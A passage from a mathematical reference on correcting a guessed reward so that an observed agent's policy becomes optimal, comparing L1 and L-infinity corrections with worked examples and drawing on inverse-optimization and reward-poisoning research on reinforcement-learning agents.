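Arcs on the best path have no excess, so the correction changes only the costs of arcs that are on the observed path but not on the best path.

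Ahuja and Orlin (1998), in *Inverse Optimization, Part II*, work through a network of twelve points. The best path, 1–2–3–6–9–12, has length 95, and the correction must make 1–2–5–8–11–12 optimal. The distances in the paper imply the arc costs in the table, which are enough to follow the whole correction.

| Arc on the observed path | Original cost | Excess | Corrected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
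| 2–5 | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| 5–8 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| 8–11 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 11–12 | 65 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 130 | 35 | 95 |

The arc 1–2 is on both paths and does not change. The arc 8–11 is off the best path but is part of a shortest route to point 11, so it has no excess either. The costs of the remaining three arcs fall by a total of 35, the difference between the two paths. One of these costs becomes negative, which would make no sense as a travel time. The program allows this unless the observer adds a lower limit.

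*Combinatorial Algorithms for Inverse Network Flow Problems* (Ahuja and Orlin, 1998) proves in a few lines that 35 is minimal. Because a path uses each arc at most once, changing the cost of one arc by 1 changes the difference in length between two paths by at most 1. The observed path is initially 35 longer than the shortest one, so no correction with a total below 35 can make it a shortest path. The three steps give a total of exactly 35, because the intermediate distances cancel when the excesses are added along the path.

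The best deviation is a complete switch from the observed path to the best one, which changes each arc's use by 1, −1 or 0. By the rule about caps, the cost of an arc on both paths, or on neither, therefore cannot change in any minimal correction. The cost of an arc only on the best path can change, since raising it may help as much as lowering a cost on the observed path, but the recipe gives a solution that leaves such costs unchanged.

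The same shortcut works for assigning people to jobs, because each pairing is either in the assignment or out of it. Ahuja and Orlin's example has five pairings, one of which is in both the given assignment and the best one. The costs of the other four fall by 0, 15, 10 and 5.

### Why the theorem fails for decision processes

The theorem also holds for a decision process with a fixed start, deterministic transitions, a definite end and no discounting, as long as the agent never visits a state twice. The occupancies are then all 0 or 1. For general processes, the theorem fails in two ways.

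First, the complete switch to the best policy may exceed the caps. In the two-town example, going to City changes the occupancy of each town by 9, so only a ninth of the switch fits. The regret is therefore nine times the size of the minimal correction, whereas for paths the two are equal.

The second difficulty is that the best deviation may not lead toward the best policy, so the observer cannot just solve the original problem and divide by the largest change in occupancy. In the process with two cities and a Country where the agent alternates between a farm and a forest, suppose City A gives a reward of 1 per step and City B gives 0.9. The agent still moves to Country. The best policy under the nominal reward is to go to City A, and the agent's regret is 9. The largest change in occupancy is also 9, so dividing the regret by it suggests a correction of 1. Lowering City A's reward by 1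 is a correction of that size, but City B is still better than Country afterward.

The capped program covers both cities together. The best deviation shifts toward City A until that city's occupancy has risen by 1, then toward City B until the farm's occupancy has fallen by 1, which happens when City B's has risen by 0.9. The profit is 1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81. City A and the farm are the only entries at their caps, and the minimal correction lowers City A's reward by 0.1 and raises the farm's by 1.71.

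To see why, suppose the observer makes the correction in small steps. At first, only City A's reward needs to be lowered, which closes the gap by 9 per unit of change, compared with 4.74 for raising the farm's reward. After a decrease of 0.1, the two cities are equally attractive, and the observer would have to lower both rewards together, which closes the gap by only 4.5 per unit of total change. Raising the farm's reward is now slightly more effective, so the rest of the correction goes there.

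The minimum-cost flow problem is closer to a decision process because its flows can be larger than 1. Solving the original problem is not enough there either. Under unit weights, Ahuja and Orlin solve a different flow problem in which goods circulate through the network, starting from the given flow, and no arc's flow may change by more than 1. This problem is generally easier than the original because every capacity is 1. A decision process needs the same kind of capped program, but a change at one state can cause a larger change at another. One extra visit to a state can produce nine discounted visits to the next, whereas a unit of goods sent around a loop in an ordinary network changes the flow on each arc of the loop by one unit.

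### Separate mistakes add up

Suppose the observer watches the agent in two unconnected settings. One is the original two-town example, and the other is a copy with its own Home, City and Country, where the reward in City is 0.2 per step instead of 1. The agent moves to Country in both. The regret in the copy is 1.8, so the copy needs a correction of 1.8/9 = 0.2.

No constraint involves entries from both settings, so the L1 program splits into two independent programs, and the smallest total change is the sum of their minimums, 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. The correction has to change at least one reward in each setting. Ten such copies in which the reward for City is 0.1 would need the same total change as one in which it is 1, so a large L1 correction can mean one serious error in the guess or many slight ones.

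How often the agent is in each setting does not affect the correction, provided that the observer requires its behavior to be optimal in both. Suppose the agent starts in the original with probability 0.9 and in the copy with probability 0.1. The copy then contributes only 0.18 to the agent's overall regret, while the original contributes 8.1. But changing a reward in the copy also has only a tenth of its usual effect on the agent's overall return, so the two factors cancel and the copy still adds 0.2 to the correction.

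When mistakes share a reward entry, the total correction can be smaller than the sum of the corrections each would need alone. Suppose there is one lasting Country and two cities that each give a reward of 1. Either city alone would require a correction of 1, but raising Country's reward by 1 corrects both mistakes, so the total is 1 rather than 2. This minimal correction is also unique. With one city, lowering City's reward ties with raising Country's, but lowering the rewards of two cities would require a total change of 2.

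### How sparse the correction is

A vector is sparse if most of its entries are zero, and the L1 norm has a reputation for producing sparse solutions. For reward correction there is a guarantee, but a weak one. With the rule for fixed V, the total change is a function of the values alone, one number for each state. The function is made of flat pieces that meet where the slack of some entry is zero. It always has a minimum at a corner, and at a corner at least as many entries have zero slack as there are states. An entry with zero slack needs no change. Hence some minimal correction changes no more entries than

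number of entries − number of states.

This bound was derived for this reference from the standard geometry of linear programs. The two-town example has four entries and three states, so one change is enough. The process with City A and City B has seven entries and five states, so the bound allows two changes, and the minimal correction makes both. In a process with 20 states and three actions in each, the bound allows 40 of the 60 rewards to change. Many corrections will change far fewer, but minimizing the L1 norm does not guarantee this.

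The guarantee also covers only some of the minimal corrections. When several corrections tie, the observer may get a mixture of them, such as lowering City and raising Country by 0.5 each. A simplex solver moves between corners of the feasible region and will return one of the sparse solutions. An interior-point solver moves through the middle of the region and may return the mixture. Two solvers can therefore change different numbers of rewards for the same problem, although the total change is the same.

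The L1 correction also does not always change as few entries as possible. With City A and City B, raising the reward for the farm by 1.9 is enough on its own, but the minimal correction changes two rewards because that lowers the total to 1.81. An observer who wants the fewest changes has to minimize the number of changed entries, known as the Hamming distance. *Some inverse optimization problems under the Hamming distance* gives algorithms for versions of the spanning tree, shortest-path tree and assignment problems in which each component has a weight and the goal is to minimize the largest weight among the components that change. For a general decision process, minimizing the count takes a yes-or-no variable for each entry, so the problem is no longer a linear program. Counting also has the drawback of ignoring size, so raising the reward for the move to Country by 9 would count the same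 as raising the reward for the farm by 1.9.

If the observer's guess is wrong in only one place, the L1 correction might also find that place, but this is not guaranteed. In signal processing, L1 minimization can recover a sparse signal exactly from a small number of measurements if the measurement matrix has certain properties. Lu devotes several chapters to these properties and to random matrices that can have them. In reward correction, the transition probabilities and the discount factor take the place of the measurement matrix, and the observer cannot choose them.

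The two-town example shows that the L1 correction can miss the entry where the guess is wrong. Suppose the guess is right about both towns, but the agent goes to Country to keep a promise, which is worth 9 to it on arrival and nothing later. The true reward then differs from the guess only in the entry for the move to Country. The L1 correction never changes that entry. It changes the reward for one or both towns instead, because a change of 1 there explains the move as well as a promise worth 9.

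## The L-infinity correction: the smallest maximum change

The L-infinity norm measures a correction by its largest change to any entry. Once one entry has changed by some amount, changing others by the same amount does not increase the norm. The smallest correction therefore tends to change every entry that can help, including those for the moves at Home, which the L1 correction leaves unchanged in the two-town example.

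### The linear program and its dual

Let θ be a bound that applies to every change. The values V and the changes δ(s, a) have to satisfy the same equalities and inequalities as in the L1 program. The new program is

minimize θ

subject to those constraints and

−θ ≤ δ(s, a) ≤ θ for every entry.

The fixed-V rule removes the corrections from the program, leaving only θ and one value V for each state as unknowns. The reduced program minimizes θ while keeping the slack under the nominal reward between −θ and θ for every observed action and at least −θ for every other action. Ahuja and Orlin reach the same reduced form for costs.

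The dual is again a search for the deviation y from the observed policy with the highest profit r̂·y. As in the L1 dual, y has to conserve flow and cannot be negative for an action the agent does not take. Only the limit on its size is different:

Σₛ,ₐ |y(s, a)| ≤ 1.

The L1 dual bounds the change in each entry's occupancy separately. The L-infinity dual bounds the total absolute change instead, so its optimal value is the largest regret per unit of total occupancy change. A deviation that achieves this maximum is called critical.

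For any correction δ that works and any deviation y that the dual allows,

r̂·y ≤ −δ·y ≤ Σₛ,ₐ |δ(s, a)| |y(s, a)| ≤ θ Σₛ,ₐ |y(s, a)| ≤ θ.

As under the L1 norm, all the inequalities become equalities when δ and y are both optimal, and δ and y then have opposite signs. The third inequality is new, and it becomes an equality only if |δ(s, a)| = θ wherever y(s, a) is not zero. Every minimal correction therefore raises a reward by the full θ if the critical deviation reduces that entry's occupancy, and lowers it by the full θ if the deviation increases it. Where the deviation leaves the occupancy unchanged, the change in reward can be anything from −θ to θ that the other constraints allow.

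### The two-town example

Every deviation in the two-town example has the form t × (1, −1, 9, −9), with a total absolute change of 20t. The budget allows t = 1/20, which corresponds to an agent that moves to City one time in twenty. The profit is 9/20 = 0.45.

| Entry | Nominal reward | Critical deviation | Correction | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, move to City | 0 | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
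| Home, move to Country | 0 | −0.05 | +0.45 | 0.45 |
| City, stay | 1 | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0.55 |
| Country, stay | 0 | −0.45 | +0.45 | 0.45 |

The critical deviation and the observed policy differ in all four entries, so all four change by 0.45 and the solution is unique. City is now worth 5.5 on arrival and Country 4.5. From Home, moving to City is worth −0.45 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.5, and moving to Country is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.5.

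When there is only one requirement to meet, the correction is the shortest move from a point to a flat boundary. Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015) derive this move in *Inverse Optimization: Closed-form Solutions, Geometry and Goodness of fit*. Under the L-infinity norm, every coordinate with a nonzero coefficient moves by the same amount, the gap divided by the sum of the absolute coefficients. They apply this result to observed decisions, but it also holds for rewards. In the two-town example, the gap is 9 and the coefficients are 1, 1, 9 and 9.

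The corrected reward is still higher for a step in City (0.55) than for a step in Country (0.45). The agent goes to Country because the move there has a positive reward and the move to City has a negative one. Minimal L1 corrections cannot produce such an agent, because they leave the moves at zero, and the two towns must then have the same reward. Changing only the towns, by 0.5 each, would also explain the behavior. Changing the two moves as well lowers the largest change only from 0.5 to 0.45 and raises the total from 1 to 1.8.

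The agent's patience has less influence on the pattern than it does under the L1 norm. For any discount factor above zero, the same calculation gives a correction of γ/2 in all four entries, with the same signs. The L1 correction switches from the towns to the moves when γ falls below 0.5. (This calculation and the examples in the rest of this section are original to this reference, except where a source is named.)

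### Rewards the agent collects can fall

The correction doesn't always raise the rewards the agent collects and lower the others, as it does in the two-town example. Suppose an agent can go straight to Country or take a scenic route that delays its arrival by one step. The reward in Country is 1 per step, every other reward is 0, and the agent takes the scenic route. Its occupancy of Country is 8.1, while an agent that went straight there would have 9, so the regret is 0.9.

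Going straight to Country adds 1 to the occupancy of the direct move and 0.9 to that of Country. It removes 1 from the move to the scenic route and 0.9 from the step spent on it. The total absolute change is 3.8, so the correction is 0.9/3.8 ≈ 0.24. Country's reward falls from 1 to 0.76, even though the agent goes there and stays forever, because a lower reward there helps explain why the agent was in no hurry to arrive.

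In many combinatorial problems, a solution either includes an element or leaves it out, and the direction of every cost change is known in advance. Bérczi, Mendoza-Cadena and Varga (2023) use this structure in *Newton-type algorithms for inverse optimization I*. Their algorithm solves the original problem to find the best alternative to the given solution, changes the costs as little as possible to make the two tie, and repeats until no alternative is better. When all elements have equal weight, the number of rounds grows at most with the square of the number of elements.

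In the scenic example, raising every reward the agent collects and lowering every other reward would take a change of 0.45, nearly twice the minimum. The increase in Country would also favor the direct route, which cancels part of the benefit. Whether an entry should rise or fall depends on the rival, and the linear program has to find the direction and the rival together.

### Minimum mean cycles

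For network flows, the dual becomes a problem with fast special-purpose algorithms. Ahuja and Orlin start with a given flow and change the arc costs to make it a minimum-cost flow. Any deviation from this flow sends goods around loops, forward along arcs with spare capacity and backward along arcs whose flow can be reduced, which saves the cost of those arcs. With unit weights, the L-infinity problem amounts to finding the loop with the lowest cost per arc, known as the minimum mean cycle. If that mean is −2, the smallest possible maximum change in an arc cost is 2.

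Suppose a driver takes two roads that cost 3 and 7, when a different route of three roads costs 5 in total. The loop that runs forward along the three roads and backward along the two saves 5 over five arcs, a mean saving of 1 per arc. Lowering the cost of each road on the driver's route by 1 and raising the cost of each of the other three by 1 makes both routes cost 8.

If there is also a road that costs 4 and can replace the driver's second road, this swap saves only 3, but over two arcs. The mean saving is therefore 1.5, and the smallest maximum change rises to the same value. The three-road route is still the cheapest, but it no longer determines the size of the correction, because its larger saving is spread over more arcs and can be offset by a smaller change to each.

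Dividing by the number of arcs works only because a loop changes the flow on all its arcs equally, which is not true of occupancies in a decision process. In the two-town example, dividing the regret by the number of entries would give 9/4 = 2.25, five times the true answer. A closer analogue is the tramp steamer problem, which Ahuja and Orlin reach when the arcs have different weights. The goal there is to find the loop with the best ratio of cost to a second quantity, which for reward correction is the total change in occupancy.

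### Quick bounds on the size

An observer can bound the L-infinity correction without solving the program. Let A be the largest advantage of any other action over the observed policy under the nominal reward. The first bound comes from raising the reward of every observed action by A/2, in every state, and lowering the reward of every other action by A/2.

The increase adds A/2 to the observed policy's reward at every step, from any starting state. An agent that takes a different action once misses the increase only at that step, so the action's advantage falls by A/2. It falls by another A/2 because the action's own reward is reduced. No advantage was larger than A, so none is positive after the correction. The minimal correction is therefore at most A/2.

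In the two-town example A is 9, so the bound is 4.5, ten times the minimum. The simple correction raises the reward in both towns by 4.5, which does not make Country more attractive relative to City. Only the changes to the two moves close the gap, by 2 for every unit of θ. The minimal correction also lowers the reward in City and raises it in Country. Each of these two changes closes the gap by another 9 per unit of θ, for a total of 20.

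A constant reward makes every policy optimal, which gives a second bound. Replacing every nominal reward with the midpoint between the highest and the lowest changes no entry by more than half their range, so the minimal L-infinity correction can never exceed that amount. The observer can judge the size of a correction against this bound. In the two-town example, half the range is 0.5, so a correction of 0.45 is nine tenths of the largest that any behavior could require from this starting guess, even though it may look modest beside a regret of 9.

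#### Bounds from research on poisoning attacks

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) analyzes almost the same program in the setting of attacks on learning systems. A learner estimates a decision process from a fixed set of data and then computes the best policy. An attacker changes the rewards in the data as little as possible so that the learner arrives at a policy of the attacker's choice. The original rewards correspond to the nominal reward, and the attacker's target to the observed policy.

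Their bounds use the optimal action values under the original rewards. In each state, take the highest optimal action value among the other actions and subtract that of the target action. Let Δ be the largest such gap over all states, or zero if none is positive. Under the L-infinity norm,

(1 − γ)/2 × Δ ≤ size of the minimal correction ≤ (1 + γ)/2 × Δ.

Ma and colleagues assume that every state-action pair appears in the data at least once. They also require the target action to beat every alternative in every state by a positive margin, which they add to the gap. The proof still works with a margin of zero.

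To close the largest gap, Δ, at least one of the two action values has to change by at least Δ/2. Raising the values of all target actions by Δ/2 and lowering all others by Δ/2 is always enough. The bounds then follow from a lemma that relates rewards to optimal action values. By this lemma, if the largest change in any action value is q, the largest change in any reward is between (1 − γ)q and (1 + γ)q.

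For the two-town example, Δ is 9, so the bounds are 0.45 and 8.55. The two policies have no entry in common and each has a total occupancy of 10, so the total change between them is 20. This is the largest change possible at this discount factor, so the minimal correction equals the lower bound.

The same paper by Ma and colleagues contains an example at the other extreme. In each of two states, an agent can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the other state for a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and the target policy is to move at every step. With a margin of 1 and the L2 norm, the attack lowers both rewards for staying to 0 and raises both rewards for moving to 1.

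Without a margin, the L-infinity correction is 0.5. Staying forever earns 10 and shares no entry with moving forever, so the ratio is 10/20. The largest advantage is 1, and half of it is also 0.5, so the two bounds are equal. The optimal action values differ by only 1, because an agent that moves once can stay from then on. The lower bound of Ma and colleagues is therefore 0.05, a tenth of the actual correction. The agent here faces the same choice at every step, so no later reward affects the choice as strongly as the towns' rewards do in the two-town example.

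The L-infinity correction changes each of the four rewards by 0.5, which sets them all to 0.5. This is the only minimal solution, and the resulting constant reward is consistent with any behavior. The same correction is also minimal under the L1 norm, with a total change of 2, but many other corrections tie with it, and some of them produce rewards that are not constant.

Ma and colleagues also compare norms on a grid where the agent must reach a goal. The target path is shorter than the optimal one but crosses two cells that each carry a penalty of 10. Under the L1 norm, the attack changes a single entry, raising the reward for one action at the goal by 3.27. The agent can repeat that action forever, so arriving sooner outweighs the two penalties. Under the L2 norm, which penalizes large changes more heavily, the attack raises the same entry by 2.14 and spreads the rest of the change along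 both paths. They did not run the L-infinity norm on the grid, but the shift from L1 to L2 is in the direction the theory predicts.

#### Average reward and overlapping futures

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, study agents that maximize their average reward per step, with no discounting. They assume that the process is ergodic, so every policy keeps returning to every state. For each action outside the target policy, they consider the policy that uses this action in one state and follows the target policy elsewhere. They divide this policy's gain in average reward by how often it visits that state. The result, χ, is the gain per use of the action and plays the role of the advantage.

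Their bounds also depend on how far any two actions can lead to different places. For each pair of state-action pairs, add up the probability that their next-state distributions have in common. Let κ be the smallest such sum. Without a margin, the bounds under the L-infinity norm are

κ/2 × (largest χ) ≤ size of the minimal correction ≤ largest χ.

The upper bound comes from lowering the reward of each tempting action by its own χ. As in the discounted case, it also works to raise the rewards of observed actions by half the largest χ and lower all the others by the same amount, which halves the upper bound under this norm. The two bounds are then nearly equal if κ is close to 1. In such a process, actions barely affect where the agent goes next, so later rewards have little effect on which action is best.

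The extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), adds discounted rewards. With the transitions held fixed, its lower bound becomes (1 − γ + γκ)/2 times the largest advantage. The bound follows from comparing an agent that follows the observed policy with one that takes a different action once and then returns to that policy. At the first step, the total absolute difference in occupancy is 2. At each later step, the difference between their state distributions is at most 1 − κ times its previous value, and discounting multiplies it by a further γ. The differences add up to at most 2/(1 − γ + γκ), and dividing the advantage by this sum gives the bound.

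At γ = 0.9, the total can reach 20 if κ is 0, as with the two towns, but it can't exceed about 3.6 if κ is 0.5. The consequences of a choice then fade quickly, so the same advantage requires a larger correction.

### Attack costs and the choice of norm

Rakhsha and colleagues consider the L-infinity norm most suitable for an offline attack, in which the attacker changes the rewards once and the agent then plans with them. For an online attack, in which the attacker alters rewards as a learning agent receives them, they favor the L1 norm because it measures the cumulative size of the changes.

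Their online L1 norm adds up changes over time steps, so an attacker's change to a reward counts again each time the agent collects it. Raising the reward for staying in Country would therefore add to this norm at every step the agent stayed there, whereas the L1 norm used in reward correction counts the change once.

To avoid having to make changes forever, Rakhsha and colleagues restrict online attacks to actions outside the target policy. In their simulations, the average change made by these attacks fell toward zero as the agent learned to avoid those actions, while the changes made by unrestricted attacks continued to accumulate. In the offline setting, the same restriction could make the largest change much bigger. In the two-town example, it allows only the reward for moving to City to change, and that reward would have to fall by 9 instead of 0.45.

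These reasons do not apply to an observer, who pays nothing for a correction. The L-infinity norm makes sense for an observer who thinks that every entry of the guess may be off by about the same amount and wants to know how large that amount must be. If every entry were off by less than 0.45, the agent would not have moved to Country.

### The worst mistake sets the bound

In the two unconnected settings discussed earlier, City's reward is 1 in the original and 0.2 in the copy. Separately, the settings need L-infinity corrections of 0.45 and 0.09. Together they need 0.45, because when a deviation mixes the two, its ratio of regret to occupancy change lies between the two separate ratios. Ten exact copies of the original would also need only 0.45, whereas the L1 total would rise to 10. The size of an L-infinity correction therefore depends on the most serious mistake, not on the number of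 mistakes.

Mistakes that involve the same entry can interact. In the scenic example, add a City that pays 1.4 per step, which the agent also passes up. Explaining why it does not go straight to Country takes a correction of 0.24, which lowers Country's reward. Explaining why it does not go to City takes 0.225 and raises that reward. Explaining both takes 0.33, more than either alone, and Country's reward rises by only 0.07.

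When the mistakes are separate, the program leaves the smaller one almost unconstrained. In the copy, it accepts any changes of up to 0.45 in either direction that together close a gap of 1.8, so the change to City's reward can be anything from −0.45 to +0.35. Depending on the solver, an observer who read a single solution as an estimate might conclude that the agent likes the copy's City less or more than in the guess.

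To find which changes are uniquely determined, the observer can fix θ at its minimum and compute the smallest and largest possible change to each entry, which takes two more linear programs per entry. In the original setting, the smallest and largest changes are equal for every entry.

Solvers can make the problem worse by returning solutions with many large changes. The reduced program has one unknown per state plus θ, so at a corner of its feasible region at least that many constraints hold exactly. Each of them corresponds to an entry that changes by the full θ. Whenever the behavior needs a correction at all, some minimal correction therefore changes at least

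number of states + 1

entries by the maximum amount. A similar theorem of Cheney's, which *Vector Space and Matrix Methods in Signal and System Theory* (2019) reports, covers equations that have no exact solution. With N unknowns, the solution that minimizes the largest error has at least N + 1 errors of that size.

The two-town example has three states, and all four entries change by the maximum. Adding the copy gives six states and eight entries, so a solver that returns a corner solution changes at least seven entries by 0.45. At least three of those are in the copy, where changes of 0.09 would have been enough.

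A second linear program can remove the unnecessary changes. The observer keeps θ at its minimum and chooses a correction within that bound that has the smallest total change. The original setting still needs a change of 0.45 in all four entries. In the copy, the observer lowers City by 0.2, raises Country by 0.2, or splits the 0.2 between them, so the total change over both settings is 2.

Another reasonable way to choose uses the Lp norms, a family between L1 and L-infinity that includes L2. These norms raise each change to the power p before adding. *Vector Space and Matrix Methods in Signal and System Theory* notes that the solutions approach an L-infinity solution as p grows. In the copy, that limit changes all four entries by 0.09, while the second-stage L1 rule changes only the towns. The observer's choice of tie-breaker therefore determines whether the smaller mistake seems to be about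 the towns alone or about both the towns and the moves.

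## Weights, margins and limits on the reward

Observers who agree on a norm can still arrive at different corrections. They may disagree about how clearly the observed action has to win, how far to trust each entry of the guess, how finely to divide the world into states, or which rewards to consider at all. (Calculations and examples in this section are original to this reference unless a source is named.)

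### Margins

A minimal correction only produces a tie, and an observer who thinks the agent had a real preference will want more. Asking for a strict preference doesn't work because, as Ma and colleagues point out for attacks, strict inequalities can leave the program without a minimum. Under the L1 norm, a total change of 1.01 makes Country strictly better than City, and so does 1.001, but there is no smallest change above 1. The observer therefore chooses a margin m > 0 and requires

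V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + m

for every action a other than the observed one. In the two-town example, the gap to close grows from 9 to 9 + m and each entry's leverage stays the same. The minimal correction has size (9 + m)/9 under the L1 norm and (9 + m)/20 under the L-infinity norm. With m = 1, these are 1.11 and 0.5.

The general formula for the size needs one extra term. Under the corrected reward, another policy loses at least m each time it takes an action that the observed policy would not take. Call the expected discounted number of such actions its departures. If the observer requires the margin in every state, then

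size of the minimal correction = max over all policies of (regret + m × departures) ÷ dual norm of (x′ − x).

A margin increases the correction more when the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. An agent that moves to City departs only once, so a margin of 1 adds 0.05 to the L-infinity correction. In the two-state example of Ma and colleagues, the observed agent moves at every step, and the rival that always stays put has 10 departures. The same margin then raises the L-infinity correction from 0.5 to 1.

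Rakhsha and colleagues set the margin on whole policies instead. They require the target policy's score (its return multiplied by 1 − γ) to exceed that of every other deterministic policy by at least ε. They prove that checking the policies that differ from the target in a single state is enough. In that state, the target action's value must exceed the other action's value by ε divided by the state's scaled occupancy (its occupancy multiplied by 1 − γ) under the deviating policy. Home has a scaled occupancy of 0.1, so ε = 0.1 is equivalent to m = 1 there. With the same ε, a state with a scaled occupancy of 0.001 would need a lead of 100. This suits an attacker who wants every deviation to noticeably lower the overall score, but it is a strange assumption for an observer, because it gives the agent its strongest preferences in the states it rarely visits.

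If every reward entry can change, any margin is possible. Ma and colleagues prove this with a reward of (1 − γ)m for every target action and −γm for every other action, which gives each target action a value of m and each alternative a value of 0. A margin also rules out every constant reward, including zero, wherever the agent has a choice.

Choosing the size of the margin is harder. The program in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* uses a margin of one unit, softened by slack variables. That program has no nominal reward, so the margin mainly sets the scale of the answer. In reward correction the nominal reward already has a scale, and m has to be in the same units. An observer who sees the agent choose Country cannot tell how much better Country was for the agent than the alternative. At m = 9, half of the two-town correction comes from the margin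 and half from the error in the guess.

### Weights

Both norms treat every entry of the guess as equally reliable. Ahuja and Orlin allow each entry its own weight. For rewards, the two objectives become

L1: minimize Σₛ,ₐ w(s, a) |δ(s, a)|

L-infinity: minimize the largest w(s, a) |δ(s, a)|

with the same constraints as before. Both are still linear programs. For positive weights, the duals still look for the deviation y with the highest nominal gain r̂·y, but its size limits change:

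L1: |y(s, a)| ≤ w(s, a) for every entry

L-infinity: Σₛ,ₐ |y(s, a)| / w(s, a) ≤ 1.

The fixed-V rule stays the same, and weights affect only which V is best.

A natural weight for an entry is the inverse of the error the observer expects in it. Suppose the observer thinks the guess could be off by 9 for a one-time reward, such as the reward for moving, but only by 1 for a reward that comes at every step. The moves then have a weight of 1/9 and the towns a weight of 1. Under the L1 norm, all four entries tie, and raising the reward for the move to Country by 9 is now a minimal correction. The solutions therefore include the agent who goes to Country to keep a promise, which was impossible without weights. Under the L-infinity norm, the rewards for the moves change by 2.25 and those for the towns by 0.25, and each change closes a quarter of the gap.

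Unequal weights can also make the correction harder to compute. With equal weights, one can correct arc costs for a given path by solving the original shortest-path problem. Ahuja and Orlin show that with unequal weights this requires solving a minimum-cost flow problem, and the same is true of assignment problems.

#### Weighting by occupancy

Weighting an entry by its occupancy counts a change every time the agent collects it. This makes sense when someone pays for the change. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, consider an interested party who offers an agent limited incentives to follow a particular policy. When the party knows the agent's reward, a linear program solves the problem. In the two-town example, the party could pay 9 for the move to Country or 1 for each step there, and the expected discounted payment would be 9 either way.

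For an observer, weights taken from the observed policy make the problem trivial. Actions the agent never takes have an occupancy of zero, so changing their rewards adds nothing to the weighted size of the correction. Lowering the reward for moving to City by 9 then explains the behavior, and the same method explains any behavior in any process, so the minimal correction always has a weighted size of zero.

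The observer can avoid this by weighting each entry by the larger of its occupancies under the two policies. The weights are then 1 for each move and 9 for each town. The weighted L1 correction has size 9, equal to the regret, and all four entries tie. The correction no longer favors long-lasting states, but only because the observer assumes that errors with the same effect on the total return are equally plausible.

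Ma and colleagues get different weights because their attacker changes individual rewards in a data set. They prove that some optimal attack changes all rewards for the same state-action pair by the same amount. Under the L1 norm, the weight of each entry is therefore proportional to how often its state-action pair appears in the data. Under the L-infinity norm, these counts have no effect. If an observer estimated r̂ by averaging recorded rewards, the weights should instead grow with the square root of the counts, because the typical error of an average shrinks at that rate. An entry seen 100 times would then have 10 times the weight of an entry seen once.

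### Splitting a state in two

The correction can change even if the observer merely describes the world differently. Suppose the observer records City as two states, day and night, which the agent visits in turn, each with a reward of 1 per step. The agent's options and the regret stay the same, but City's occupancy of 9 is split into about 4.74 for day and 4.26 for night.

Under the L1 norm, removing City's reward now takes two changes of 1, for a total of 2. Raising Country's reward by 1 is still enough, and is now the only minimal correction. An observer who could not tell before whether the agent disliked City or liked Country would now conclude that it likes Country, even though the agent has not changed.

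If the observer splits Country as well, no entry's occupancy changes by more than 4.74, and the minimal L1 correction rises to 1.9. This correction lowers the daytime reward in City, raises the daytime reward in Country, or combines the two. It leaves the nighttime rewards unchanged only because day comes first and discounting gives it slightly more weight.

The L-infinity correction stays at 0.45 in both cases because the occupancy changes still add up to 20. Splitting a state cannot increase this correction, since the observer can apply the state's original change to both parts. Splitting can reduce the correction if the observed agent spends more time than its rival in one part and less in the other.

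Weights can partly undo the effect of splitting City. If the observer divides City's weight of 1 in proportion to occupancy, with 0.53 for day and 0.47 for night, then lowering both rewards by 1 is again a weighted change of 1, which ties with raising Country's reward. Equal weights of 0.5 would not restore the tie, because lowering the daytime reward alone by 1.9 would be a weighted change of only 0.95. A simpler remedy is to require day and night to have the same reward and count the change once.

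### Shaping and rescaling the guess

Other ways of rewriting the problem leave the corrections exactly as they were. In potential-based shaping, one chooses a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and adds

F(s, a) = γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to each reward. The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. Designers use shaping to make agents learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that it preserves the optimal policies. Apart from positive linear transformations, which rescale the reward and may add a constant, no other change is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the process.

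Shaping the nominal reward also leaves the set of minimal corrections unchanged. To prove this, take any reward r and values V that satisfy the constraints for the observed policy. Replace r with r + F and V with V − Φ. The right side of the constraint for each action becomes

r(s, a) + F(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − Φ(s).

Both sides of every constraint have fallen by Φ(s), so all the equalities and inequalities still hold, with the same margin. Subtracting F reverses the step. A reward r therefore makes the observed policy optimal exactly when r + F does. Setting r = r̂ + δ shows that δ corrects r̂ exactly when it corrects r̂ + F. The two guesses have the same feasible corrections, so they have the same smallest ones under any norm and any weights. (The proof assumes that every entry can change freely. A limit on the corrected reward,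 such as a ban on negative rewards, can break the result.)

*MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers* (2024) proves that a transformation of this kind preserves the advantage of every action under every policy. The paper uses the transformation to put a process into a "normal" form, in which all optimal values are zero. Each action of the optimal policy then has a reward of zero, and every other action has a reward equal to its advantage.

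For the two-town example, the normal form has a reward of −9 for moving to Country and 0 for everything else. This looks like a very different guess, in which City has no appeal and the agent only dislikes moving to Country. The minimal corrections are still the same as before, and under the L1 norm they don't change the −9 entry.

Shaping the correction itself changes its size. For example, one correction raises Country's reward by 1 per step. Shaping it with a potential of 10 for Country and 0 for the other states produces a correction that raises the reward for the move to Country by 9 and leaves Country's own reward unchanged. The two corrected rewards rank all policies the same way, so observing behavior in this process could not distinguish them. Yet the L1 norm of the shaped correction is nine times that of the original.

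Multiplying r̂ by a positive number c keeps the same policies optimal but also multiplies every minimal correction by c, because r̂ + δ makes the observed policy optimal exactly when c(r̂ + δ) does. If the reward for City is 100 instead of 1, the corrections have sizes 100 and 45. With a margin m, this scaling holds only if m is also multiplied by c. Adding a constant to every entry of r̂ does not change the minimal corrections, because it is a form of shaping in which all states have the same potential.

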